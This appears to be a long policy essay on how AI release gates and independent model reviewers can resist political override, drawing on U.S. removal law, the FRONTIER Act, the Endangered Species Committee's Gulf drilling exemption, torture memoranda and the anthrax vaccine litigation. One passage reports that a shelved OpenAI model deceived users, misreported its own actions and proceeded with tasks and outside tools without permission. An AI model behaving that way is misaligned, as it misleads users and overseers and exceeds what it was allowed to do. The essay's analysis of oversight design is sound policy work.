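The U.S. Constitution limits how far the law can protect an American AI reviewer from dismissal. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The statute let a president remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

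The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it for him. It counted three FTC activities as executive: making binding rules, issuing orders through its own hearings, and suing companies on the government's behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the opinion's broader statement that an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties".

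An agency that can forbid a company to release a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the president could dismiss its head at will. A body that only investigates and reports might still qualify for protection from dismissal. The U.S. Supreme Court did not define the outer limits of executive power, and it cited an earlier distinction between enforcement and work "of an investigative and informative nature" that assists Congress. In the United States, an AI reviewer may therefore have the strongest legal protection from dismissal if it has no power to block a release.

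The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is a special case. On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to keep in place an order that stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, one of its governors, while her lawsuit continued, according to Ballotpedia. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as also upholding the governors' legal protection because of the bank's distinct history. A new AI agency could not rely on that history, which goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States.

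Less than a month after the ruling, Rasser proposed fixed, staggered terms for the leaders of an AI review agency. Such terms are still possible, but a president could end one early, so they would mainly force an official who wanted a second term to win approval again. Proposals that place the gate inside an ordinary department offer even less separation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would put mandatory testing in the Department of Energy. Under that bill, the secretary who wanted the waiver in the grid case would also run the department that tests the model.

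Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, which is a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote. Suppose a five-member board needs four members present and four votes to approve a model, and the president's party may hold only three seats. If the president fires the two members who object, the remaining three lack a quorum, which delays the release at least until the Senate confirms a replacement.

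This design works only if the default is no release. Under the American AI Security Act's default of release, the president could fire two members and wait for the model to be released. The design's drawbacks are that two members could block a useful model and a hostile Senate could stop every release by refusing to fill seats. Emergency restrictions should not need the same quorum, because a president could then block them by firing members.

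The ruling also leaves open how far Congress can protect inferior officers, who work under a more senior official. In older cases the Court allowed some protection for inferior officers with limited duties. Those cases probably would not cover the FRONTIER Act's new under secretary for AI security, who would write regulations, and the bill does not try to protect the post. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one line in the bill's definitions creates the job. The appointment would not need Senate confirmation, unlike those of the department's other under secretaries. The July bill also omits the $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts that an earlier draft had authorised.

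### Veto holders outside the executive branch

Federal judges are much harder to remove than agency heads. They can serve for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay. A statute could require the energy secretary to get a judge's approval before waiving a test, much as officials need court orders for surveillance. The judge would only have to determine whether the core checks had taken place and what the results were, not assess the science. But both the government and the developer might want the release, leaving nobody in court to oppose it. The statute should provide for a lawyer to argue against the release, with access to the reviewer's evidence.

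The Government Accountability Office investigates for Congress. Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term, but the president cannot. The office could test models and publish the results, but it could not block a release, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give power to execute the law to an official it can remove.

A president cannot dismiss foreign reviewers either, but he can influence them, as the White House showed in September when it interrupted the British institute's access to American models. Rasser wants allies to recognise one another's security evaluations, which would save companies from repeating tests. A British refusal to approve a model could close the British market to it, but would not stop an American utility from using it. In a crisis, a British evaluation would be useful mainly because it would provide a second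 set of results that American officials could not rewrite.

Another approach is to split the veto between several bodies, so that a release needs more than one key. Suppose each key holder has a 30% chance of giving in to pressure to approve a dangerous model, and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one. If the holders decide independently, the results are:

| Rule for release | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model blocked |
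|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 30% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three key holders to approve a release gives strong protection, but it blocks more than a quarter of safe models, some of which might be useful in an emergency. The protection also depends on the holders being independent of each other. If the same president can dismiss all three, one threat may sway them all, and the chance of a dangerous release could return to nearly 30%. A judge, an agency and a developer's safety committee would make better key holders than three offices in one department.

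### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private assessors called independent verification organisations. A developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and access to its systems and staff on request, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The verifier would report at least every six months to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad report. The developer would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days.

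The verifiers have no veto. If a verifier reports that a model's safeguards are too weak but sees no imminent catastrophe, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. The developer sends its full response to the under secretary by day 30. Nothing in the section on verifiers requires the developer to take the model off the market in the meantime.

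The verifier's 72-hour warning of an imminent catastrophic risk does not compel action either. Only the commerce secretary can issue an emergency order, and according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. A secretary who wanted the model in use could decline to act on the warning. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

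The verifiers' independence is also incomplete. Each developer chooses its own verifier, and the bill's verification section does not stop it from switching to a more agreeable one, though later regulations might. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the Commerce Department would require verifiers to be institutionally independent of the companies they assess. But the department would also control their licences, and officials who wanted a release could use that control to pressure them. The bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits if a catastrophe occurs, which removes one reason to soften a report but weakens the penalty for careless work.

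Congress could turn this advice into a veto by making a verifier's approval a condition of release, but that might reduce support for the idea. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports Representative Sam Liccardo's view that third-party auditing already appeals to both large developers and safety advocates. Developers may be more willing to accept auditors who cannot stop a launch.

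### Embedded evaluators, auditors and board committees

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can see problems that a visitor with a few days' access would miss, but they may depend on the company for their passes, computers and continued work. Because the pledges are voluntary, either company could end the arrangement. To hold a veto, an embedded evaluator would need a contract or statute that protected their position, allowed them to publish and gave legal force to their refusal to approve a release.

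The White House accord of 29 September calls for an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor normally checks whether a company followed its own procedures, and may report after the release. A committee of directors is better able to stop a launch, because it can have authority over the chief executive. But its members owe duties to the company, and the accord is not legally enforceable.

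OpenAI already has a stronger arrangement on paper. In October 2025, as part of its corporate restructuring, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its board's safety and security committee could halt a release. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, so they could object if OpenAI ignored the committee under federal pressure. But they would first have to learn that OpenAI had done so, and a court might not act before the model was in use.

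### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's internal safety staff can stop a release if its leaders accept their findings. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model deceived users more often than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report its actions accurately. It also went ahead with tasks without permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

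OpenAI was under considerable commercial pressure because the model was meant for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and its developer conference was a day away. The tests in its internal review counted against the release, and the company followed the result.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the release is not yet evidence of how a veto would fare in a declared emergency. No official was demanding the model, and nobody could claim that people would die without it. OpenAI also had other products to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two models to its GPT-6 range the week before and said more would follow soon. Recent security incidents had made caution good for its reputation, and customers had their own reasons to avoid a model that misreports its work. In the grid case, the same safety staff might face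 a cabinet secretary and grateful customers, and the model might have no substitute.

A government might also try to force a company to release a model. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to prioritize certain national defence orders. It is untested whether this power covers a model that a developer has refused to release, but an internal veto gives the company no clear legal right to resist.

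### Is an unelected veto legitimate?

Critics of independent reviewers argue that voters should be able to remove whoever decides in a national crisis. The majority in *Slaughter* made a general version of this argument, quoting Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility" and adding that officials free of the president often become more dependent on Congress. A reviewer may also know a lot about models but very little about a war. And because reviewers will get more blame for a release that goes wrong than for blocking a useful one, they have a reason to refuse too often.

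Elected legislators would create and define the veto and could repeal it, which partly answers the objection that its holder is unelected. Democracies also let unelected judges stop governments from doing things that voters want. This answer is weaker in an emergency, because a legislature may not be able to change a mistaken rule before people are harmed.

A narrower veto addresses more of the objection. The reviewer could refuse release only when a model had failed, or not completed, one of a few core checks named by Congress. It would have no say over whether to fight a war or how to restore the power. It would have to give written reasons within a day, and the refusal would lapse once the model passed. Trusted-partner release could still give forty engineers access to a model that had passed its weapons checks.

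Elections cannot replace the veto. Voters can punish a president who dismisses a reviewer, but only if they learn about the dismissal, and an election cannot undo the release. The veto also protects people outside the country, who cannot vote in its elections.

None of this helps if the reviewer is wrong and people are dying because of the refusal. Elected officials then need a way to overrule the refusal openly and under their own names. Griffin's decision in 2006 shows how easily one person can overrule a reviewer. A safer process would require several officials to review the failed test, vote, and publish their reasons before the release. American law already gives a committee of senior officials a similar power to override protections for endangered species.

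## What happened to an override designed to be hard to use?

The Endangered Species Committee can let a federal project go ahead even if it will wipe out a species. Congress designed this override to be hard to use, and the committee granted only two exemptions in its first 47 years. On 31 March 2026 it exempted an entire industry under a clause that no defence secretary had used before.

### A dam and a law with no exception

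The Endangered Species Act of 1973 works much like a release gate. Before a federal agency builds, funds or permits something that may harm a protected species, it must consult the government's wildlife biologists. They write a biological opinion on whether the project is likely to jeopardise the species. If it is, they look for a change to the project that would avoid the harm. Under the original Act, the project could not go ahead if they couldn't find one.

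In the year Congress passed the Act, a zoologist found a three-inch fish called the snail darter in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was building the Tellico Dam there, and the reservoir would destroy the fish's only known habitat. By the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court, the dam was almost complete and had cost more than $100 million. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Court voted six to three to stop the dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, predicted that Congress would soon amend the Act.

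Within five months, Congress created the committee and told it to quickly consider Tellico and the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened the habitat of whooping cranes downstream. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, pointed out that the dam was 95% complete and its benefits still did not justify the cost of finishing it. The committee exempted Grayrocks, on conditions that protected the cranes' habitat.

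Tellico's supporters went back to Congress. In June 1979 Representative John Duncan of Tennessee offered an amendment to a spending bill for energy and water projects, and the House accepted it in under a minute without hearing it read. The amendment, called a rider because it was attached to an unrelated bill, exempted the dam from the Act and every other law blocking it. The Senate agreed by 48 votes to 44. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September, and the reservoir began to fill in November.

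Apart from the lack of an emergency, the committee's refusal meets the three conditions for a check that held. The members examined the project, they turned it down, and the Authority did not flood the valley until Congress changed the law eight months later. The refusal is good evidence that the committee could resist pressure from local politicians and from the large sum already spent, but it is no evidence of how the committee would act during a war. When Congress voted, it could not have counted on the snail darter surviving. The fish survived because biologists moved some and found others elsewhere, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022.

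### The ordinary route

Only three kinds of applicant can ask for an exemption: the federal agency behind the project, the governor of an affected state, or a company that needs a federal permit or licence. They can apply only after the biologists have finished their opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that the interior or commerce secretary first decides whether the request deserves to go further. The secretary then holds a formal hearing and writes a report, and the committee can vote only after receiving it. To grant an exemption, the committee must find that:

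- no reasonable and prudent alternative to the project exists;
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, and it is in the public interest;
- it matters to a whole region or to the nation;
- nobody has made an irreversible commitment of resources that the Act forbids.

It must also order reasonable measures to limit the harm, at the applicant's expense.

In a case that affects one state, the committee has seven members. Six are federal officials: the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The president appoints the seventh to represent the state. Mondaq's *Invoking The "God Squad" In A National Energy Emergency* (2026) notes that an exemption needs at least five votes. Members must vote in person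 at an open meeting and cannot send a deputy.

The committee is not independent, since six of its seven members work for the president and he chooses the seventh. The override is hard to use because someone has to prove at a hearing that no alternative exists, and then at least five members have to publicly put their names to a decision that could cause an extinction.

### The spotted owl

The committee did not meet again until 1992, when the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management wanted to sell timber from 44 tracts of Oregon forest where the northern spotted owl lived. After a long hearing, the committee exempted 13 of the tracts by five votes to two, with five votes being the minimum needed.

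According to press reports citing unnamed officials, the White House had summoned at least three committee members and pressed them to vote yes. Environmental groups challenged this in the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the court ruled that the committee's proceedings were enough like a trial that the usual ban on privately lobbying decision-makers applied, and that the ban covered the president and his staff. The court ordered a hearing to determine whether the contacts had happened, but the new Clinton administration withdrew the timber application.

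Later accounts of the case differ. *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026) reports only that the request was withdrawn, while *Gulf environmental groups sue Trump administration over decision to exempt all Gulf* (Earthjustice, 2026) says a court overturned the exemption. The court's order and the withdrawal both mattered, but no judge ruled that the exemption should have been denied.

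The committee clearly carried out a review in 1992 and turned down 31 of the 44 sales, so it could refuse at least part of a request. Whether it could have refused the other 13 depends on what happened in the White House meetings, if there were any. The ban on private contacts would be useful in an AI gate, where the energy secretary might phone the reviewers on the evening of day 12. But the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision strengthened the president's control over officials who use executive power, so a court today might be less willing to apply such a ban to him.

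### The clause that Congress left beside it

The 1978 amendments also created a much shorter route. Under section 7(j), the committee "shall grant an exemption" for any agency action if the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security, whatever the rest of the Act provides. The clause does not define national security, require a declared emergency, set a standard of evidence or limit how long the exemption lasts. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether the hearing and the findings are still required.

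Nobody used section 7(j) for 47 years. Anyone reviewing the Act in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the clause was harmless, and taken the committee's rare meetings as evidence that exemptions were hard to get.

### The Gulf of Mexico exemption

In May 2025 government biologists concluded in an opinion on oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico that, without precautions, the industry could jeopardise the Rice's whale. The whale lives only in the Gulf, about 51 remain, and ships sometimes strike them. The opinion required precautions, which the companies followed while they continued to drill. Environmental groups sued because they thought the precautions were too weak, while Louisiana and others sued because they thought the precautions were too strict.

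On 26 January 2026 the Interior Department, whose bureaus regulate the drilling, warned the Pentagon that the lawsuits could halt production. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a finding on 13 March, and his department sent it to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, asking him to convene the committee, which he chairs (Department of War, 2026). Burgum announced a meeting three days later. Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026), in *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*, report that Interior did not disclose the national security basis until it had to answer a lawsuit the following week.

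At the meeting on 31 March, which Hegseth attended as a "guest", all six federal members voted for the exemption. No state representative signed the order. According to Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, the members said that section 7(j) gave them no discretion to vote otherwise. In their written decision, the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), they likewise concluded that the application rules and the standards for an exemption no longer applied once the defence secretary had made his finding.

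The members themselves said this vote could not have ended in a refusal, so it fails the second condition. It arguably fails the first too, because the committee met but held no hearing on the whale and weighed no alternatives. Only one of the finding's 103 paragraphs considers the effect on protected species, and there the committee concludes that the exemption would not materially increase the risk to them.

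An application through the ordinary route would probably have been refused. *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026), from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), points out that nobody had applied for an exemption. An applicant would also have had to show that no reasonable alternative existed, but the companies were already working under one.

The exemption covers all existing leases in the area and new ones issued through 2029. The biological opinion assumes a lease lasts about 40 years, so some of the exempt drilling could continue until around 2069. Earthjustice, a nonprofit law firm, counts at least 20 endangered and threatened species that the exempt activities could affect. Each earlier case concerned one project and one species.

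### The government's case

The United States was at war with Iran, which was trying to block oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. On the day of the vote, the average American petrol price passed $4 a gallon for the first time since 2022. The Gulf of Mexico produces about two million barrels of oil a day, roughly 15% of the country's crude. According to the Department of War's finding, seven Gulf refineries supply fuel to 85 military bases. If Gulf production stopped, the national emergency reserve could supply only about 625,000 barrels a day because of limited pipelines.

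The legal risk was also real. In August 2024 a federal judge in Maryland struck down an earlier biological opinion, and the industry warned that a gap before the next one could halt or seriously slow its work. Hegseth argued that he did not have to wait for a court to stop production before acting. A defence secretary who waited and then lost two million barrels a day during a war would find it hard to justify having waited.

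Critics reply that protecting species had not come into conflict with producing oil. The president of Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, told Brown that the Act had not slowed "an iota of oil" from the Gulf. Earthjustice (2026), in a complaint filed for several groups, argues that Hegseth gave no evidence of such a conflict, only of a court order that might come later. Harvard EELP's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* (2026) notes that Hegseth himself acknowledged that operations did not then face a halt.

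Recent court rulings support the critics. The Maryland judge postponed her order until the biologists had written a new opinion, so there was no gap. In January 2026 a court in Louisiana found parts of the new opinion unlawful but left it in force. Both courts found fault with an opinion without causing the possible shutdown described in the finding. The finding's estimate that oil prices would rise by 19–24% in 2027 also assumes a lasting loss of Gulf production. According to a footnote, a short interruption would have smaller effects.

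Besides a shutdown, Hegseth gave two other grounds, each of which he considered sufficient alone: lawsuits take up officials' time, and uncertainty discourages investment. Those grounds would apply to almost any rule that people can enforce in court. An AI developer could make the same arguments against a release gate on any ordinary day, because review takes up engineers' time and investors dislike not knowing the launch date.

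### The lawsuits

Eight months after the vote, no court had ruled on whether the finding was justified. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026), an environmental group, sued before the committee met. According to Clearinghouse's *Center For Biological Diversity v. Burgum* (2026), a judge in Washington refused to stop the meeting, partly because his court probably lacked jurisdiction and partly because the government had not yet made a final decision. The group then amended its complaint to challenge the exemption, and other environmental groups filed two more suits.

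The Washington court dismissed all three suits in November, on the 16th, 20th and 23rd. It held that Congress required every challenge to a committee exemption to be filed directly in the appeals courts, according to dpa-AFX's *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026). The environmental groups had also filed petitions in the appeals courts, but these ended up in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana and Texas, and the groups asked it to dismiss them. On 1 December, the law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reported that the groups could still appeal the Washington rulings.

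The groups are partly to blame for the delay, because the committee's order had named the appeals courts from the start. Meanwhile, the exemption ended the lawsuit that Hegseth had cited to justify it. In June the Maryland court dismissed that challenge to the 2025 biological opinion as moot because the opinion no longer had to satisfy the Act, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision For Oil And Gas* (2026).

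The only challenge left in the Fifth Circuit comes from oil and gas interests, and the court will hear it on 6 January 2027. The case concerns whether the committee can attach protective measures to an exemption. The committee's order kept the precautions in the biological opinions, including those against ship strikes, although Harvard's lawyers doubt that anyone can enforce them under the Act. If the industry wins, it could keep the exemption without the conditions.

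### What an AI gate can learn from this

Suppose Congress copied this scheme for AI. A seven-member committee could override a refusal to release a model after a hearing, with five public votes, but it would have to approve any release that the defence secretary found necessary for national security. On day 12 of the grid review, nobody would apply for a hearing. The defence secretary would sign a finding that afternoon, and the committee would meet as soon as its members could assemble. The hearing and the five-vote requirement would protect the public only when the defence secretary didn't want the release.

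The long disuse of section 7(j) makes this harder to notice. Successive defence secretaries left it unused out of habit, and perhaps because they didn't need it, but neither reason would stop the next secretary from using it. A drafter should therefore judge an exception by the largest release it permits, not by how often anyone has used it.

Much of the trouble came from the words "shall grant", which let Hegseth decide only whether national security required an exemption, and let the committee avoid deciding whether the benefit was worth the risk to the whale. A better clause would let the defence secretary's finding bring a case before the committee quickly, but leave the committee free to refuse. In the grid case, the defence secretary could establish that the military needs power restored. The committee would still have to decide whether an approved model could do the job, and whether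 the country could risk ignoring the failed or unfinished test.

The six officials serve at the president's pleasure and might well have voted the same way with full discretion. But two members voted no in 1992, and in 1979 the whole committee voted against a dam that powerful members of Congress wanted. Members who are free to refuse also have to defend their votes, whereas in 2026 they could say that the law left them no choice.

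The same section of the Act contains a much tighter exception, section 7(p). After the president declares a major disaster, he can make the committee's findings himself, but only for work that repairs or replaces a public facility substantially as it was. He must find that the work is needed to prevent a repeat of the disaster and reduce the danger to life, and that the emergency leaves no time for the ordinary procedure. For example, he could use section 7(p) to rebuild a washed-out bridge, but not to exempt every road in the state.

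The Gulf exemption could have been similarly narrow, taking effect only if a court struck down the biological opinion and ending when the biologists issued a new one. After the Maryland ruling in August 2024, they took about nine months to do so. An exemption of that length would have addressed Hegseth's main fear without covering four decades of drilling.

The equivalent for an AI gate is a waiver that covers one named model, applies to the utilities that have lost power, and lasts until the missing tests are finished. What the committee granted would correspond to exempting every model from every developer through 2029 because a lawsuit might one day delay one of them.

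The statute should also end the waiver if a developer persuades a court to strike out one of its conditions, such as the limit of forty engineers. Otherwise, a developer could gain by winning the release and then attacking the safeguards. The statute should name one court that can hear a challenge, state who may bring it, and set a deadline in days. In the Gulf cases, it took eight months to establish which court had jurisdiction. By then, a model released to the public on day 12 would have spread far beyond the power companies.

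## Can a law forbid waivers altogether?

The defence secretary was able to exempt Gulf drilling from the Endangered Species Act in 2026 because Congress had left a broad exception in the law. A drafter might conclude that a release gate should have no exceptions. A statute can forbid them in four ways, but each still leaves officials room to argue for a waiver.

| Form | What the gate statute would contain | What officials could still argue |
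|---|---|---|
| Silence | No waiver clause | Another law, such as an emergency statute, supplies the power |
| Express bar on waiver | No official may waive the core checks, in an emergency or otherwise | What they did was not a waiver |
| Exclusive-means clause | Officials may allow a release only through this procedure | A later law created another procedure |
| Express-reference rule | A later law creates an exception only if it names this statute | The later law is clear enough without the name |

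Suppose that on day 13 of the grid review, the day after the attack, Congress lets the energy secretary "take all measures necessary to restore power". If the gate statute doesn't address later laws, the secretary can argue that those words allow skipping the unfinished tests. An express-reference rule, under which a later law overrides the gate statute only if it names it, gives a court a reason to disagree, because the new law never mentions the gate. The National Emergencies Act contains a rule of this kind.

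None of the four forms binds Congress. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature can repeal any act that an earlier one could pass. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to an 1871 statute that kept old criminal penalties in force unless a new law expressly cancelled them. Congress had reduced sentences for crack cocaine in 2010 without mentioning people who had already committed their crimes but had not yet been sentenced. The Court held that the lower sentences applied to them anyway, because Congress can change an earlier rule by implication.

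The bars are still useful because Congress can't repeal them as quickly as the energy secretary can make a phone call. Both houses must pass a bill, and members usually have to vote in public, although a repeal can get very little scrutiny, as happened with the rider that saved the Tellico Dam. Until Congress acts, people harmed by a breach can ask a court to enforce the bar.

### The ban on torture

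The UN Convention against Torture (1984) has the strongest wording in force. Under Article 2, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, and the article lists war, the threat of war, political instability and any other public emergency. An order from a superior cannot justify it either. But a government can leave the convention a year after giving notice.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects only a short list of rights from ever being suspended. In an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a government may suspend many others, such as freedom of movement, as far as the situation strictly requires. It must tell the other parties to the Covenant which rights it has suspended and why. It may never suspend the right to life, the bans on torture, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive criminal law,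 the right to recognition as a person before the law, or freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Some of these rights are limited by their own wording. For example, the Covenant forbids "arbitrary" killing, so an army can kill enemy soldiers without its government suspending the right to life.

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on prisoners. The United States had joined the Convention against Torture in 1994 and had made torture abroad a crime under a statute with no waiver clause. On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, issued two memoranda signed by its head, Jay Bybee. In the first, the office interpreted the statute as covering only physical pain like that of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", or mental harm lasting months or years.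 In the second, it approved ten techniques for use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which simulates drowning. CIA interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

The first memorandum also argued that Congress could not restrict interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief, and that an interrogator might plead necessity. But the approval of the ten techniques relied on a narrow reading of the crime, so nobody had to admit to making an exception.

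The first memorandum leaked in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who by then ran the office, withdrew it within weeks. Its replacement that December dropped the organ-failure standard but kept, in a footnote, the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees. The office approved waterboarding again in May 2005. In January 2009 President Obama barred officials from relying on these opinions, and the office withdrew more of them that year. In 2012 the Justice Department closed its last investigations into the CIA's interrogations without bringing charges.

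Officials could treat a release gate the same way. A secret opinion might conclude that a model passes the biological weapons test unless it can guide a complete novice through every step. The 2002 definition lasted 22 months in secret but only weeks once it became public. This suggests that a legal opinion interpreting a core check should have no effect until the government publishes it.

### The anthrax vaccine

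Some veterans of the 1991 Gulf War suspected that unapproved drugs had caused their unexplained illnesses. In 1998 Congress banned the armed forces from giving service members investigational drugs, or drugs unapproved for their intended use, without informed consent. Under the U.S. Code, only the president can waive consent, and only in writing, on national security grounds and for a particular military operation.

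The Pentagon began requiring anthrax vaccination the same year. More than 1.3 million people had received the shots by 2005, according to CIDRAP News' *Judge OKs optional anthrax shots for troops* (2005). Hundreds of troops refused, and the military punished some of them or forced them out.

The anthrax vaccine had been licensed since 1970, but it was unclear whether the licence covered inhaled anthrax, the form that troops would face in an attack. In the main trial, of workers in goat-hair mills, only five people caught inhalation anthrax. None of the five had received the vaccine, but an expert panel reviewing the vaccine for the FDA considered this too few cases to judge whether it protected against the inhaled form. In 1997 the Pentagon asked the FDA whether it objected to reading the licence as covering inhaled anthrax. An FDA official replied that this was "not inconsistent with the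 current label". On that reading, the consent law did not apply, so the president did not have to sign a waiver.

Six service members and civilian contract workers sued in March 2003. In *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*, decided on 22 December, Judge Emmet Sullivan (2003) found that the vaccine was investigational for this use and ordered the Pentagon to stop vaccinating service members without consent. The government argued that the plaintiffs' injuries were speculative, but he answered that an injection without either consent or a presidential waiver was itself an injury. If the need was truly urgent, he wrote, a presidential waiver would be an "expeditious end to this controversy".

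The government did not seek one. Eight days later, the FDA announced that the vaccine was safe and effective against all forms of anthrax, completing a rule it had proposed 18 years earlier. Sullivan (2004), in *Doe v. Rumsfeld*, called the timing "arguably highly suspicious" but suspended his order for everyone except the six plaintiffs. On 27 October 2004, Sullivan (2004), in *John Doe #1 v. Donald H. Rumsfeld*, struck down the new rule because the public had not been able to comment on the claim about inhaled anthrax. He did not decide whether the vaccine worked. This time his order protected everyone in the programme.

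Congress had created another route, the emergency use authorisation, in July 2004. That December the deputy defense secretary found a "significant potential" for a military emergency involving anthrax, and the health secretary declared an emergency on 14 January 2005. The FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Anthrax Vaccine Adsorbed* (2005) took effect on 27 January and was the first use of the power. The agency wrote that it considered the use unapproved only because of the court's order.

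The Pentagon then asked the judge to accept the authorisation as a "third option" alongside consent and a presidential waiver. He agreed in an order of 6 April 2005 (*John Doe #1 v. Donald H. Rumsfeld*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), but only for volunteers, and he did not rule on whether the authorisation was lawful. The authorisation already required the military to let people refuse. In 2003 Congress had also provided that only the president could waive the duty to tell troops about their right to refuse. The day after the October 2004 ruling, an amendment removed two of the three grounds for such a waiver, as the notes reproduced on CustomsMobile show. The president could still waive the duty on national security grounds, but no longer because telling the troops was not feasible or was against their best interests.

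Vaccination resumed in 2005, mostly for troops assigned to the Middle East and Korea. The FDA took public comments and issued a new order in December that again classified the vaccine as effective against inhaled anthrax. The shots stayed voluntary for a time, and the Air Force's Air Education and Training Command reported that half of eligible personnel had accepted them. In October 2006 the Pentagon announced it would make them compulsory again for people at higher risk. Federal courts upheld the FDA's new order in 2008 and 2009.

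The right to refuse therefore survived the declared emergency. It meets the three conditions for a check that held, because the military offered people a choice, many did not accept, and the programme went ahead without them. The requirement for the president's signature also survived, but the military made vaccination compulsory again without that signature once the FDA had repeated its decision by the proper procedure. It could do so because the bar covered only unapproved uses, and the executive branch decided which uses were approved.

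The president's signature still mattered in 2021. The Department of Justice concluded in an opinion that, for COVID-19 vaccines under emergency authorisation, the law required only that people be told they could refuse, so employers could still demand vaccination. The Pentagon nevertheless made its mandate depend on full FDA approval, which came that August. It had planned to ask President Biden to act by mid-September if approval was late.

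### A law built for waiver

Congress took the opposite approach to barriers on the US border. In 1996 it allowed the government to waive two environmental laws to build them. In 2005 it let the homeland security secretary waive "all legal requirements" that he decides, in his sole discretion, must be waived to build quickly. The secretary doesn't need an emergency declaration or anyone else's agreement, and the power has no expiry date. An early version of the 2005 law would have barred courts from reviewing the waivers, as a Congressional Research Service memorandum explains. The final law allows only constitutional claims, which opponents must file within 60 days, and the losing side can appeal only by asking the Supreme Court to take the case.

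Secretaries have used the power under Presidents George W. Bush, Trump and Biden. Two waivers in April 2008 set aside more than 30 laws along about 470 miles of border. In October 2023 the Biden administration, which had opposed building a wall, waived 26 laws for barriers in south Texas.

Courts have done little to limit the waiver power. California and several environmental groups challenged waivers from 2017 and lost in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Decision May Help Pave the Way* describes their arguments that the power covered only fences Congress had specifically required, and that the Constitution did not let Congress give a secretary so much power over other laws. In 2019, Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson held in *Center for Biological Diversity v. McAleenan* that federal courts cannot hear any non-constitutional challenge to such a waiver, and she rejected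 the constitutional claims too.

The secretary must at least publish each waiver, so the public knows which laws no longer apply. The 2002 memoranda gave the public no such notice. But publication has not made the waivers rare. The effects of a fence are easier to study afterward than those of a model, and an unlawful fence can be taken down.

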